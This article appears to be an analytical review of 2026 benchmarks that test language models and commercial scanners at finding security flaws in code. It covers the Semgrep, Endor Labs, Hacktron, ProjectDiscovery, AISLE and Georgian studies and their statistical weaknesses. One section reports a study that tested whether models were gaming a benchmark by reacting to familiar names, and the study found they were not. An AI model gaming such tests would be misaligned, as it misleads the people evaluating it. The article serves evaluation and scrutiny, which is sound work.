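The prompt-only column does not isolate the effect of the model. Opus ran in Claude Code, and its row is labeled "Opus 4.8/4.7", so it seems to combine two models. The table lists GPT-5.5's harness as Codex, with the note "Katie assumes, does not know". Claude Code may have been the better harness.

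A July test, reported in Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026), makes that explanation less likely. Semgrep ran every prompt-only model in the same minimal harness, built with the open-source library Pydantic AI. Opus 4.8 still beat GPT-5.5, by 34.3% to 23.8%. GPT-5.5 still won inside the pipeline, but only by 48.1% to 44.8%.

The July figures also suggest a reason, which is that GPT-5.5 was worse than Opus at deciding where to look but about as good at judging the code. With only a prompt, GPT-5.5 found 14% of the flaws and Opus found 21%. The pipeline lists an application's endpoints and directs the model to each, so the model doesn't have to decide where to look. Inside the pipeline, GPT-5.5 found 36% and Opus found 32%, both with a precision of 73%.

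The evidence for the June headline, "GLM 5.2 beats Claude in our Cyber Benchmarks", is weaker. Semgrep compared GLM-5.2's 39% with 32% for Claude Code, which is roughly the average of the table's two Claude Code rows, 37% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for the row labelled Opus 4.8/4.7. GLM-5.2 scored two points higher than Claude Code with Opus 4.6, but in a different harness. Semgrep warns that the results come from "one task, one dataset, one run" and are not a like-for-like comparison of the models themselves.

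CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 on several cyber benchmarks and ranked it below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and about level with Opus 4.6. Semgrep also found GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 about level, at 39% and 37%. The rest of CAISI's ranking may differ from Semgrep's because of the type of flaw tested, since a model can be good at finding IDORs without being strong at cyber tasks generally.

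### Checking whether the models had understood the flaws

The attention to GLM-5.2 raised the question of whether its score came from understanding the code or from a shortcut, such as reacting to familiar names. For Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), published on 17 July, researchers tested five models and their own pipeline in four ways:

- They repaired a flaw that the model had reported, then scanned again. The report should disappear.
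- They replaced the names of functions and variables with meaningless ones. The report should remain.
- They looked at safe code that resembled the flaws, such as a function that only administrators can call. The model should not flag it.
- They repeated the scan to see whether the same flaws turned up each time, and how many turned up in total.

These checks used only one of the four code bases, the one where models had scored worst. It contained 27 known IDORs, and each configuration scanned it five times. Every configuration got a perfect score of 1 on the first check and between 0.97 and 1 on the third. On the renaming check, Opus 4.8 scored 1 but GPT-5.5 and Semgrep's pipeline scored 0.78, so some of their findings disappeared when only the names had changed.

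The repeated scans showed clearer differences between the models. The table below converts Semgrep's percentages to flaw counts. A stability of 1 means the model found the same flaws every time.

| Configuration | Different flaws found in five scans (of 27) | Average recall per scan | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 7 | 16% | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 14% | 0.63 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5 | 16% | 0.84 |
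| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 14% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 15% | 1.00 |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.6) | 6 | 21% | 0.93 |

In a single scan, the five unaided models performed almost equally. On this code base, GLM-5.2's June lead over the Claude models was gone, and so was most of the pipeline's advantage. Over five scans, the open-weight models found more flaws because their findings varied more from scan to scan. A test that runs each model once would not measure this benefit, and a customer who scans only once would not get it.

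All five models found the same four flaws. Four more were found by some models but not others, and every model missed the remaining 19. Semgrep's pipeline found two of those 19. Kimi K2.7 found seven flaws, and combining the results of all five models added only one more.

Semgrep concluded that none of the models was "gaming" the benchmark. The first and third checks support this, because a model that reacted only to names or to the general shape of the code would have kept reporting repaired functions and flagged the safe ones. But the checks cover only the four to seven flaws found per configuration. These numbers are so small that the published uncertainty range for Kimi K2.7's renaming score extends to 1.07, although a share cannot exceed 1.

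The 19 missed flaws suggest that the models' understanding is more limited. In about half of them, the access logic was spread across several functions along the request's path. Others were as simple as the flaws the models had caught. The models found every IDOR in the code for downloading files, a standard example in tutorials, but missed flaws with the same structure in code for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep writes that the models had learned "the canonical pattern, not general reasoning". This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion, in the same post, that every model "reasons soundly" about what it finds. Perhaps the models can assess an access check correctly once they flag it, but mainly flag checks in the kinds of places where they have seen such flaws before.

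The researchers also tried GLM-5.2 on server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets attackers make a server send requests of their choosing. In the same code base, the share of known flaws it found over repeated scans fell from 22% to 5.6%, although it still flagged none of the safe look-alikes.

### Scores that rest on a few flaws

The table below gives the F1 scores, in per cent, from five of Semgrep's posts. It leaves out Semgrep's own pipeline. The 28% for Opus 4.8 comes from the combined Claude Code row described above.

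| Model | 12 June | 22 June | 22 July | 14 August | 25 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | – | 65.6 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 31.4 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 33.0 | – | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 38.9 | – | 37.2 |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 34.0 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 39 | 34.5 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.4 | 28 | 34.3 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
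| GPT-5.5 | 16.3 | 20 | 23.8 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | – | 23.8 | 20.0 |

Where the two August figures match, Semgrep seems to have reprinted the same run. GLM-5.2's score fell from 39% to 26.8% in under two months, although its weights had not changed. Opus 4.8's score rose by 13 points, then lost most of that gain. The ranking of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models (the cheap Luna, the mid-range Terra and the flagship Sol) reversed between July and August.

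Luna's score rose by 17 points between July and August, while GLM-5.2's fell by eight. A longer list of flaws or a stricter scoring rule can't explain all of the changes, because either would have pushed every score down. Differences in the number of runs may explain some of them. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol …* (2026), published on 13 July, describes ten runs for "all of our benchmarks", but the June post described one. Settings may matter too, since Semgrep labelled the effort setting for its Opus 4.7 and 4.8 results "high" in late August but gave no such label in July.

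Semgrep's conclusions changed along with its scores. In July it advised caution about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, partly because only 68% of its reports were right, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Semgrep had delayed the post to check the numbers again and wrote, "We're sure now." In the August results, 76% of Kimi K3's reports were right, compared with 68% for Opus 4.8. Semgrep's other objection, which has not been overturned, was that Kimi K3 averaged an F1 of about 6% on the largest of the four code bases, while GLM and the leading commercial models averaged around 20%.

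Part of the instability probably comes from how few flaws each score represents. Semgrep publishes percentages instead of counts, but a share of a short list can take only certain values, so readers can often work out the counts. On 14 August Semgrep gave Opus 4.8 a precision of 68.0% and a recall of 14.3%. Those figures fit 17 correct reports out of 25, and 17 flaws found out of 119. GLM-5.2's 82.6% and 16.0% fit 19 correct reports out of 23, and 19 flaws found out of 119. Six of the eleven rows fit a list of 119 flaws, and the three rows for xAI's Grok models fit a list of 115.

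The number 119 is an inference. Semgrep has not published it, and on 25 August it said that the list contained 144 real flaws. But Semgrep's cost figures support the inference. It reports that a run of Opus 4.8 cost $17.61, and it had earlier put the cost per real flaw at $1.04, which implies 17 flaws. For GLM-5.2, $4.29 per run and $0.23 per flaw imply about 19. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a recall of 6.7%, which no whole number of flaws out of 144 can produce in a single run.

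If the inference is right, GLM-5.2 found two more flaws than Opus 4.8 in August and raised four fewer false alarms. If each of the 119 flaws had the same 14% chance of being found, Opus 4.8's count would typically vary by about four in either direction by chance. The real variation is probably smaller, since some flaws are easy enough to be found in every run, but a gap of two is still too small to rank the models. Semgrep also ran Kimi K3 through two hosting companies, Fireworks and OpenRouter, and the results are consistent with 29 flaws found through one and 26 through the other. That difference of three, for a single model, is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8.

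Opus 5's first place looks more reliable than the size of its lead. Its lead over Luna fell from almost 18 points on 14 August to three on 25 August, and Semgrep did not explain the change. Neither of Opus 5's results is consistent with a single run on 119 flaws. Both are consistent with a list of only 34 flaws or with two pooled runs on the full list. If the list had only 34 flaws, Opus 5 would have been tested on less code than the models it beat.

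Semgrep published its 25 August post mainly to compare Claude Mythos with the other models on this benchmark. Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, a recall of 13.9%, which ranked 15th of 17 configurations. Its precision was 80.0%. These results are weak evidence about the model because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, which was searching for many kinds of flaw, while the other models were prompted to look only for IDORs. Semgrep also used a language model to decide whether Mythos's reports matched the list of flaws, but used fixed rules for the other models. It acknowledged both differences and wrote that the choice of matching rule had changed its results enough to justify new runs. Semgrep also reported in the post that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses.

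Two days later, Semgrep (2026) reported that its pipeline had found 63 IDORs that Mythos had missed, and that human reviewers had confirmed them all. The pipeline found 40 of the 63 in all three runs, so luck does not explain most of the difference. Its recall was 59.9%, but only 57.5% of its reports were correct. This result has the same weakness, because Semgrep again compared a search for one type of flaw with a search for many.

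### GLM-5.3 on two benchmarks

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model "state of the art on CyberGym for vulnerability discovery". According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all three attempted the full set of 1,507 tasks, GLM-5.3 led Mythos 5 by about 11 tasks. A lead that small could be due to chance, so "level with the best" would be a safer description than "state of the art".

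On the same day, Semgrep gave GLM-5.3 an F1 score of 23.8%. The model scored lower than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and about a third as high as Opus 5. Sol almost tied with GLM-5.3 on CyberGym but scored nearly twice as high in Semgrep's results of 25 August.

CyberGym and Semgrep's benchmark cover different languages and types of flaw, and Semgrep said in 2025 that CyberGym's C and C++ data did not apply to web applications. The benchmarks also differ in how much the model has to search. In its main setting, CyberGym gives the model what Anthropic calls a "high-level description of the weakness". In Semgrep's test, the model knows only the type of flaw and has to decide which of many endpoints to examine.

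GLM-5.3's results fit this explanation. In Semgrep's benchmark, 81.6% of its reports were correct, so it could usually recognise a missing check when it examined the right code. But it found only 13.9% of the flaws on the list. CyberGym's main setting barely tests a model's ability to find the right code to examine.

It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 is worse than GLM-5.2 at finding IDORs. Semgrep warned on 14 August that the three-point drop might be ordinary variation, and promised to run both models several more times and update the post. A later copy of the post has no such update. The 25 August table gives GLM-5.3 a new, lower score of 20.0% and repeats the old score for GLM-5.2, but Semgrep does not say how many runs produced the new score. Still, both of GLM-5.3's scores are below all three Semgrep has published for GLM-5.2, so a real decline on this type of flaw is more likely than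 not.

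## Endor Labs' test of its own scanner against Claude and Codex

Semgrep's benchmark covers a single type of flaw. On 30 June 2026 Endor Labs, which also sells code-scanning software, published a test that covers many types. Johnson and Durieux (2026) report in *Benchmarking Endor Labs AI SAST* that the company's scanner found 192 real flaws in eight open-source projects, 2.6 times as many as Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.5 times as many as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The same data imply that about half of the scanner's reports were wrong, which the post's text does not mention.

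The scanner is called AI SAST. SAST stands for "static application security testing", which means examining source code without running it. The scanner maps how the parts of a program call each other and how data moves between them. Language-model agents then screen each function, analyse the suspicious ones, and try to remove false alarms. Claude and Codex got a prompt to find vulnerabilities and had to search the code themselves. Endor Labs also ran four conventional scanners. The test projects use Java, Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, C# and Go, and range from deliberately flawed training applications to software resembling ordinary business systems.

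### A list built from the tools' own findings

Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these projects, so Endor Labs' researchers made one. They pooled all the reports they judged correct from the seven tools, removed duplicates by hand, added flaws from their own manual review and verified each entry.

Recall measured against a pooled list is an upper bound on true recall. The pool contains only the tools' confirmed findings, so it leaves out any flaw that every tool missed. If the eight projects contained 200 such flaws, AI SAST's recall would fall from 43.5% to about 30%. The other tools' recall would fall in the same proportion, so the ratio of 2.6 to 1 would not change.

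A list of known flaws pooled from only a few tools' findings can be very incomplete. *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* (Carettoni, 2026) describes how the consultancy Doyensec compared two automated penetration-testing products, Aikido and XBOW, and checked every finding by hand. Aikido, which sponsored the work, says its product found 49 flaws in two applications and XBOW found 31, but only three were the same. The overlap was small partly because XBOW worked without the source code. Still, a list built from Aikido's findings alone would have left out 28 of the 77 known flaws.

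Endor Labs' list is probably more complete than that, because it includes about 250 flaws, out of about 440, that the company's own AI SAST missed. None of the six rivals found more than 18 flaws that every other tool missed, so at most 108 of the 250 were found by only one rival. The rest were found by more than one rival or by the researchers' manual review.

Endor Labs' staff decided which findings were real, including 63 that only their product, AI SAST, had reported. Most of these were missing access checks, login failures and errors in business logic. One of the post's three examples seems to come from outside the test, because it is in a Rust library and Rust is not among the six languages tested. Even if the staff were wrong about all 63, AI SAST would still lead Claude, with 129 flaws found, about 1.7 times Claude's total.

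Snyk (2026), a competitor, took a more openly circular approach the day before, using its own scanner's 44 findings as the reference list. The scanner therefore scored 100%, and Snyk warned readers that this was not a measure of accuracy. In one application, Claude models reported a database flaw in all 25 runs. Snyk thinks the flaw is probably real, but its scanner had missed it, so it counted against the models.

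Endor Labs scored each tool only on the languages and projects that tool supports. This is fair to a scanner that cannot analyze Go, but two tools' recall figures may be based on different lists of flaws, so a tool can rank higher on recall than another that found more flaws. CodeQL, a conventional scanner, had a recall of 21.1%. That would be about 93 flaws on the full list and fewer on a shorter one, but the post's text does not give the length of CodeQL's list.

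### Twice as many flaws, and half the reports wrong

For its own product, Endor Labs states recall (0.435) and F1 (0.465) in the text, but not precision. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the missing figure:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.465 × 0.435 / (0.870 − 0.465) ≈ 0.50

AI SAST made 192 correct reports with a precision of 0.50, which means it also raised about 192 false alarms. This is consistent with another figure in the post, according to which AI SAST raised "about 60% fewer" false alarms than two scanners with over 460 each, or roughly 190.

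The table applies the same calculation to three of the other tools. Figures marked "about" are calculated, and the recall figures for these three tools assume that Endor Labs scored them on the full list.

| Tool | Real flaws found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs AI SAST | 192 | about 192 | about 50% | 43.5% |
| Semgrep, free edition | about 80 | over 460 | about 15% | about 18% |
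| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 74 | about 29 | 71.8% | about 17% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | about 55 | about 9 | 85.9% | about 12% |

Endor Labs' AI SAST finds far more flaws than Claude, but half of its reports are wrong, so an accurate advertisement could favor either product. The difference between the two rows is more useful to a buyer. Replacing Claude with AI SAST would find about 118 more real flaws and raise 163 more false alarms. If a developer needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm, the company would spend about 40 minutes on false alarms for each extra real flaw. Many companies would accept that for a serious flaw but not for a trivial one.

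The severity of the extra flaws therefore matters. AI SAST found 72 high-severity flaws, compared with 17 for the best conventional scanner. Its lead was much smaller for critical flaws, the most serious group, at 46 to 38. The text doesn't include this breakdown for Claude or Codex.

It is also unclear how many scans these totals represent. Endor Labs ran the AI tools "multiple times" and reported "the aggregate", which could be an average or a merged list. The figures fit whole numbers of reports (74 correct out of 103 for Claude, and 55 out of 64 for Codex), which suggests a merged list. If so, a customer who scanned once would get fewer real flaws than the table shows, and probably fewer false alarms.

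*AI SAST* (Johnson, 2026), a later Endor Labs page promoting a company whitepaper, cites the favourable figure of 192 flaws and describes conventional scanners as noisy, but does not give the precision of Endor Labs' own product.

### The choice of opponents

Endor Labs tested the free edition of Semgrep, which is much weaker than the paid one. Semgrep says in its documentation that the free edition cannot follow data beyond a single function or file. In a Doyensec study (Semgrep, 2025), the free edition found 16 flaws in WebGoat, a training application that Endor Labs also used, while the paid edition found 24. In another training application, the counts were 21 and 36. If the paid edition had the same advantage on Endor Labs' projects, it would have found about 130 flaws, and AI SAST would have found about 1.5 times as many flaws as Semgrep instead of 2.4 times as many. This estimate is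 rough because it relies on two applications from a study that Semgrep paid for.

Another of the four conventional scanners, Opengrep, is a modified copy of Semgrep's free edition. Endor Labs helped launch it, as SecurityWeek's *Endor Labs and Allies Launch Opengrep, Reviving True OSS for SAST* reported, and uses it for its own rule-based scans. So two of the four conventional scanners were closely related, and neither was a rival's best product.

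Contract terms may explain the choice, because Semgrep forbids customers to benchmark its paid service for competitive purposes without written consent, while the free engine has an open-source licence. Endor Labs similarly forbids customers to benchmark its services against a competitor's. Outsiders who want to check the 192 flaws would therefore need the company's permission to run the product.

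In *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, Miller and Heymann told the US standards agency NIST that licence clauses banning the publication of test results leave users dependent on vendors' claims. Miller had published a comparison of two leading scanners in 2009. Both products' licences now prohibit publishing such results. Years after the comparison appeared, one of the companies demanded that Miller's university withdraw it, but the university refused.

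The comparison with Claude and Codex has a different weakness, because it sets an unnamed model with extensive scaffolding against two named models with none. AI SAST is itself built on a language model, which Endor Labs does not name in its documentation. The company's terms say that outside providers supply some of its models, so the product may run on a version of Claude or GPT. Endor Labs also does not report what any of the three cost to run.

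This is still useful evidence for a buyer choosing between AI SAST and a simple prompt to Claude. It also supports the narrow claim that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 miss most flaws when they have to search large projects unaided. On one large Java project, they examined less than 10% of the security-relevant code. But the test can't show how many flaws either model would recognise if directed to the right code, or whether AI SAST's advantage comes from its scaffolding or its model. To separate those two effects, Endor Labs would have had to run the same model with and without the scaffolding, as Semgrep did with its own pipeline.

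The best defence of Endor Labs' test is that customers buy whole systems. Stiefel (2026), in *Endor Labs Named a Representative Vendor in the 2026 Gartner® Innovation Insight*, cites the research firm Gartner's view that the harness matters more than the model. If Gartner is right, it would be odd to test a product without its harness, the part that its maker built. Vendors also know the field and can pay specialists to check hundreds of reports by hand, which few academic teams can afford. Hacktron, which sells automated penetration tests, says that buyers can judge a product only by running it beside a competitor, and that the cost stops almost all of them from trying.

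This is a good defence of testing products, but it does not justify conclusions about models. Endor Labs has also run a more controlled test. Stiefel describes two agents with the same model and prompts, only one of which received the company's analysis of the code. They reached the same answers on a set of security tasks, but the agent with the analysis used 6.6 million tokens and the other used 79.5 million. This isolates the effect of the analysis on token use, but not on the number of flaws found.

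### Tests by Hacktron and ProjectDiscovery

In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested the same models with and without Hacktron's scaffolding. GPT-5.5 scored 89% with the scaffolding and 49% in Codex, a difference of 40 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46% with the scaffolding and 43% in Claude Code, a difference of only 3 points. The eight models tested with the scaffolding scored between 20% and 89%. These results suggest that the choice of model mattered at least as much as the scaffolding.

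Hacktron had less control over the code and the answers than Endor Labs did. Doyensec had drawn two applications at random from 442 candidates for its comparison of Aikido and XBOW, and Hacktron chose one of them, Fider, which collects user feedback. Hacktron scored the models against 15 flaws that Aikido and XBOW had reported and Fider's maintainers had repaired. Hacktron's staff therefore did not decide which flaws were real, but a model got no credit for finding a flaw that both products had missed.

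The percentages make small differences look large. They are consistent with a scoring rule that gives five points for a critical flaw, three for a high-severity one and one for a medium one. GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 flaws when run in Hacktron's system and 7 when run in Codex. Pedhapati and colleagues publish no false-alarm figures, so a model that reported everything suspicious would have scored well.

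ProjectDiscovery kept much more control over its test. *Inside the benchmark*, by Chaddha and Cao, reports that the company had AI coding tools write three applications from its own prompts and had its researchers judge every finding. Neo, its product, had 66 valid findings and 5 false alarms, while Claude Code had 41 valid findings and 24 false alarms. Neo could test suspected vulnerabilities on the running application, but Claude could only read the code. In one case Claude reported that users could make themselves administrators by editing their profiles. Neo tried this edit, saw that the user's role had not changed and dropped the finding.

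Some of Chaddha and Cao's judgements also favoured Neo. They counted a warning from Claude about password comparison as false because no attacker could exploit it in practice, although they agreed that the code broke good practice. Yet their 74 valid findings include 12 in a category they define as not directly exploitable. Neo also found four of the 74 in follow-up testing after the first results were out, though adding these lowered Claude's share of the list only slightly, from 59% to 55%. ProjectDiscovery published the applications and the confirmed flaws, so other companies can rerun the test and dispute the list.

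### Counting credited vulnerabilities

AISLE doesn't build a list. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort argues that his company matches Claude Mythos at finding flaws because it has received as much public credit for them. His evidence is CVEs, the public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities. AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic announced its flaw there, which made the tally three each. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one. Anthropic's was among AISLE's five, and AISLE had reported it 63 days earlier.

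This evidence has an advantage over the tests by Endor Labs and ProjectDiscovery because the software's maintainers decide whether a flaw is real, and they gain nothing from AISLE's sales. The flaws were also new, so no model could have memorised them, and they were in heavily examined code. The record is strong evidence that AISLE's system finds real vulnerabilities in difficult targets.

It is much weaker evidence that AISLE matches Mythos. CVE counts do not include false alarms, money spent or code searched without success. Fort acknowledges that both companies may have findings that are not yet public, and that he does not know whether Anthropic searched all of OpenSSL. The number of unpublished findings is large, since almost all of the flaws that Anthropic reported in April were still unpatched. AISLE had also been reporting OpenSSL flaws since 2025, months before Anthropic announced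 Mythos.

The FreeBSD tally is too small to show that the two systems are equally effective. If both found flaws at the same rate, six flaws would split three to three about 31% of the time. If one found flaws at twice the rate of the other, the same split would occur about 22% of the time.

Fort also cites a ranking by the University of California, Berkeley, in which AISLE leads three of eight categories and Anthropic and Google lead one each. The ranking comes from an independent group, but it uses the same public CVE records and so has the same gaps.

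## Georgian's test of 24 configurations, and two other controlled tests

Three tests from autumn 2026 controlled more conditions than Endor Labs did. The most thorough is the October study by Galea Curmi and Wilde of the investment firm Georgian (Galea Curmi is also at the University of Toronto). They gave every model the same scaffolding and ran every configuration twice.

### How the Georgian test worked

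The target was a gateway, a program that passes requests from applications to the companies that host language models. Galea Curmi and Wilde use the pseudonym Conduit for it because some of its flaws are still unpatched. Its TypeScript source code is public, but nobody had published the flaws when the scans ran.

The scaffolding was DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, to which Galea Curmi and Wilde added their own stages for checking the results. The whole process has six steps:

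1. DeepSec searches the code for suspicious patterns and picks out about 150 files.
2. The model reads these files in batches and reports flaws, with a severity for each. It may read the code but not run it.
3. In a new session, the same model reviews its own reports and drops those it no longer believes.
4. A matching stage splits reports that describe several problems and merges reports that describe the same one, so each run gets credit for a flaw only once.
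5. A model from a different family checks each new flaw against the source code.
6. A new flaw counts as confirmed only if a working proof reproduces it on a private copy of the software.

One of the confirmed flaws let a caller influence where Conduit sent requests, which carried the credentials for a provider's service. Conduit had checks against this, but an outdated route skipped them, and no check covered the final address.

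The reviewers also separated security flaws, such as a crash that an attacker's input can trigger, from ordinary bugs, such as the same crash caused by a faulty internal settings file. Across 48 runs, the models found 265 distinct security flaws and 511 bugs.

The proofs make this list more reliable than one based on a vendor's opinion, but it does not represent the maintainers' judgment. Galea Curmi and Wilde expect that maintainers would consider some of the flaws tolerable risks or already block them with protections outside the code. They also say that the models usually overstate severity, based on maintainers' feedback, so the count of 91 critical or high-severity flaws is probably too high.

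### What the configurations found

The table shows 11 of the 24 configurations, with the confirmed security flaws from each run.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average | False-report rate | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 108 | 84 | 96.0 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
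| Composer-2.5 | 93 | 90 | 91.5 | 11.2% | $0.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68 | 71 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 49 | 51 | 50.0 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 64 | 49.5 | 12.0% | $1.17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

False-report rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 to 34.5% for MiniMax-M3. Price was a poor predictor of results. For example, Luna found more flaws than Opus 5 at about a twelfth of the cost per flaw. These costs are approximate because some are actual bills and others are estimates from list prices. They exclude the cost of the later review and proofs.

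GLM-5.3 did best, but its two runs together found only 160 of the 265 flaws (60.4%), and its average run found 46%. The list of 265 is also incomplete. Galea Curmi and Wilde's further work on Conduit confirmed another 65 defects, including both security flaws and bugs, that did not appear in the final results of any of the 48 runs.

A model's rank also depends on which findings count. Opus 5 ranked eleventh by security flaws, twelfth by critical and high-severity flaws, and third by security flaws and bugs combined. GLM-5.3 ranked first by security flaws and by the combined count, but Luna beat it on critical and high-severity flaws.

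GLM-5.3 led Opus 5 here but trailed it in Semgrep's August test, where its main weakness was finding the right code to examine. That weakness matters much less when DeepSec chooses the files and supplies them in batches, which probably explains part of the difference. The two tests also cover different kinds of flaws. Only 25 of the 265 flaws here concern logins or access rights, the group that would include IDORs. Another 68 are ways around the gateway's own guardrails and policies, and 55 involve server-side request forgery or similar attacks.

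GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 also ran in different agent programs, which may account for some of the gap between them.

### What self-review threw away

The self-review in step 3 is realistic, since few people would act on a model's unfiltered reports, but it also discards real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde checked the reports that 12 of the configurations had dropped. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, of which 680 (55%) were correct.

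That figure overstates the harm, because a model often dropped one report of a flaw and kept another. With duplicates removed, the 12 configurations kept 3,979 correct findings and wrongly lost 455, about 10% of the total. These figures include bugs and add up all the runs, so the same flaw can count many times. Twenty-seven of the rejected defects were missing from the shared list, and each passed both the independent review and the proof.

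Models differed greatly in how strictly they filtered their own reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same false-report rate, 5.5% and 5.9%, but DeepSeek's self-review discarded about 23% of the real defects it had found, while Sol's discarded less than 2%. DeepSeek's low rate therefore came partly from strict filtering that also removed correct reports. A buyer who saw only the false-report rates would not know that a looser filter might yield considerably more real defects from DeepSeek.

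### Two runs of the same model

Galea Curmi and Wilde measure the agreement between a model's two runs with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = flaws found in both runs / flaws found in at least one run

GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in its first run and 115 in its second, with 82 found in both. Together the runs found 127 + 115 − 82 = 160 distinct flaws, so the index is 82/160, or 0.51. The index ranges from 0, for lists with no flaws in common, to 1, for identical lists. At 0.5, two lists of equal length share two thirds of their entries.

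The index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 across the 24 configurations, but both extremes came from weak models that found few flaws. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite found 13 flaws in one run and 10 in the next, with 6 in common. Gemma found 19, then the same 19 plus 4 more, which made it the most consistent model, though one of the least useful. The other 22 configurations scored between 0.41 and 0.62.

Some of this variation comes from a few settings that changed between runs, rather than from chance. Opus 4.8's reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works through a problem before it answers, went from high to maximum, and its count rose from 35 to 64. Opus 4.6 had the same change, but its count fell from 68 to 62. Qwen 3.8 moved to a different hosting company, which also changed how it called its tools, and its count dropped from 108 to 84.

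Results also vary between runs on other security tasks. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a known flaw in a software library affected a project that used it. They ran each configuration three times on 75 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average F1 of 81.6% and GPT-5.5 had 79.9%, but their standard deviations, which measure the typical distance of a run from the average, were 3.8 and 8.0 points. A single run of each could easily have put GPT-5.5 first. Because of this kind of variation, TrustedSec gave each model 100 attempts at every challenge in *Benchmarking Self Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*. TrustedSec points out that with ten attempts, pass rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two successes.

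Variation between runs makes models harder to rank, but it can help someone looking for flaws. According to PentesterLab (2026), Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws, and pooling each model's three runs substantially raised the share of flaws found for most models. Pooling also gives the user more reports to check.

### Changing the prompt and the context

In their second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde kept the screening and self-review fixed and varied what the model received during the investigation. They tested GPT-5.5, the cheaper Composer-2.5 from the coding tool Cursor, and two open-weight models (the mid-sized GLM-5.1 and the small Gemma-4-31B).

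The minimal prompt was only an instruction to review the code for vulnerabilities without running it. The engineered prompt, reused from the first experiment, included an instruction to think like an attacker, a list of about 27 types of flaw, guidance on rating severity and descriptions of common false alarms. In the main version with added context, Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave the model a call graph they had built with CodeQL, the conventional code-analysis tool. The graph showed which functions call each other, where outside data enters the program and where the program does something risky with that data.

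The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs, with the cost per run in brackets.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 ($100) | 86.5 ($108) | 80.0 ($107) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6) | 91.5 ($20) | 87.0 ($5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13) | 71.5 ($71) | 42.0 ($24) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 ($0.12) | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) |

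GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many flaws with the engineered prompt (81 and 62 in two runs) as with the minimal one (36 and 25), a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Its false-report rate also rose from 13% to 28%, and it cost five times as much to run.

The engineered prompt also reversed the order of the two best models. GPT-5.5 led Composer by an average of 7.5 flaws with the minimal prompt and trailed it by an average of 5 with the engineered one. A vendor could therefore truthfully report either model as the winner by choosing the prompt. The reversal is less certain than the gain for GLM-5.1, because some of the runs were very close. With the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 led by 88 to 74 in the first run and 72 to 71 in the second. With the engineered prompt, Composer led by 93 to 91 and then 90 to 82.

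Galea Curmi and Wilde mainly conclude that a better harness helps weaker models most. From the first column to the last, the total number of flaws, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. As the researchers acknowledge, these increases combine the effects of the prompt and the call graph. The middle column separates the two. Once a model had the engineered prompt, adding the CodeQL graph raised the yield only for Gemma, the smallest model, and lowered it for the other three. However, a small check on C and C++ files showed slight gains for all four.

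Adding a call graph built with a different tool did raise GPT-5.5's average, from 86.5 to 91.0. The two runs with the call graph had counts of 99 and 83, compared with 91 and 82 for the engineered prompt alone, so almost all of the gain came from one run.

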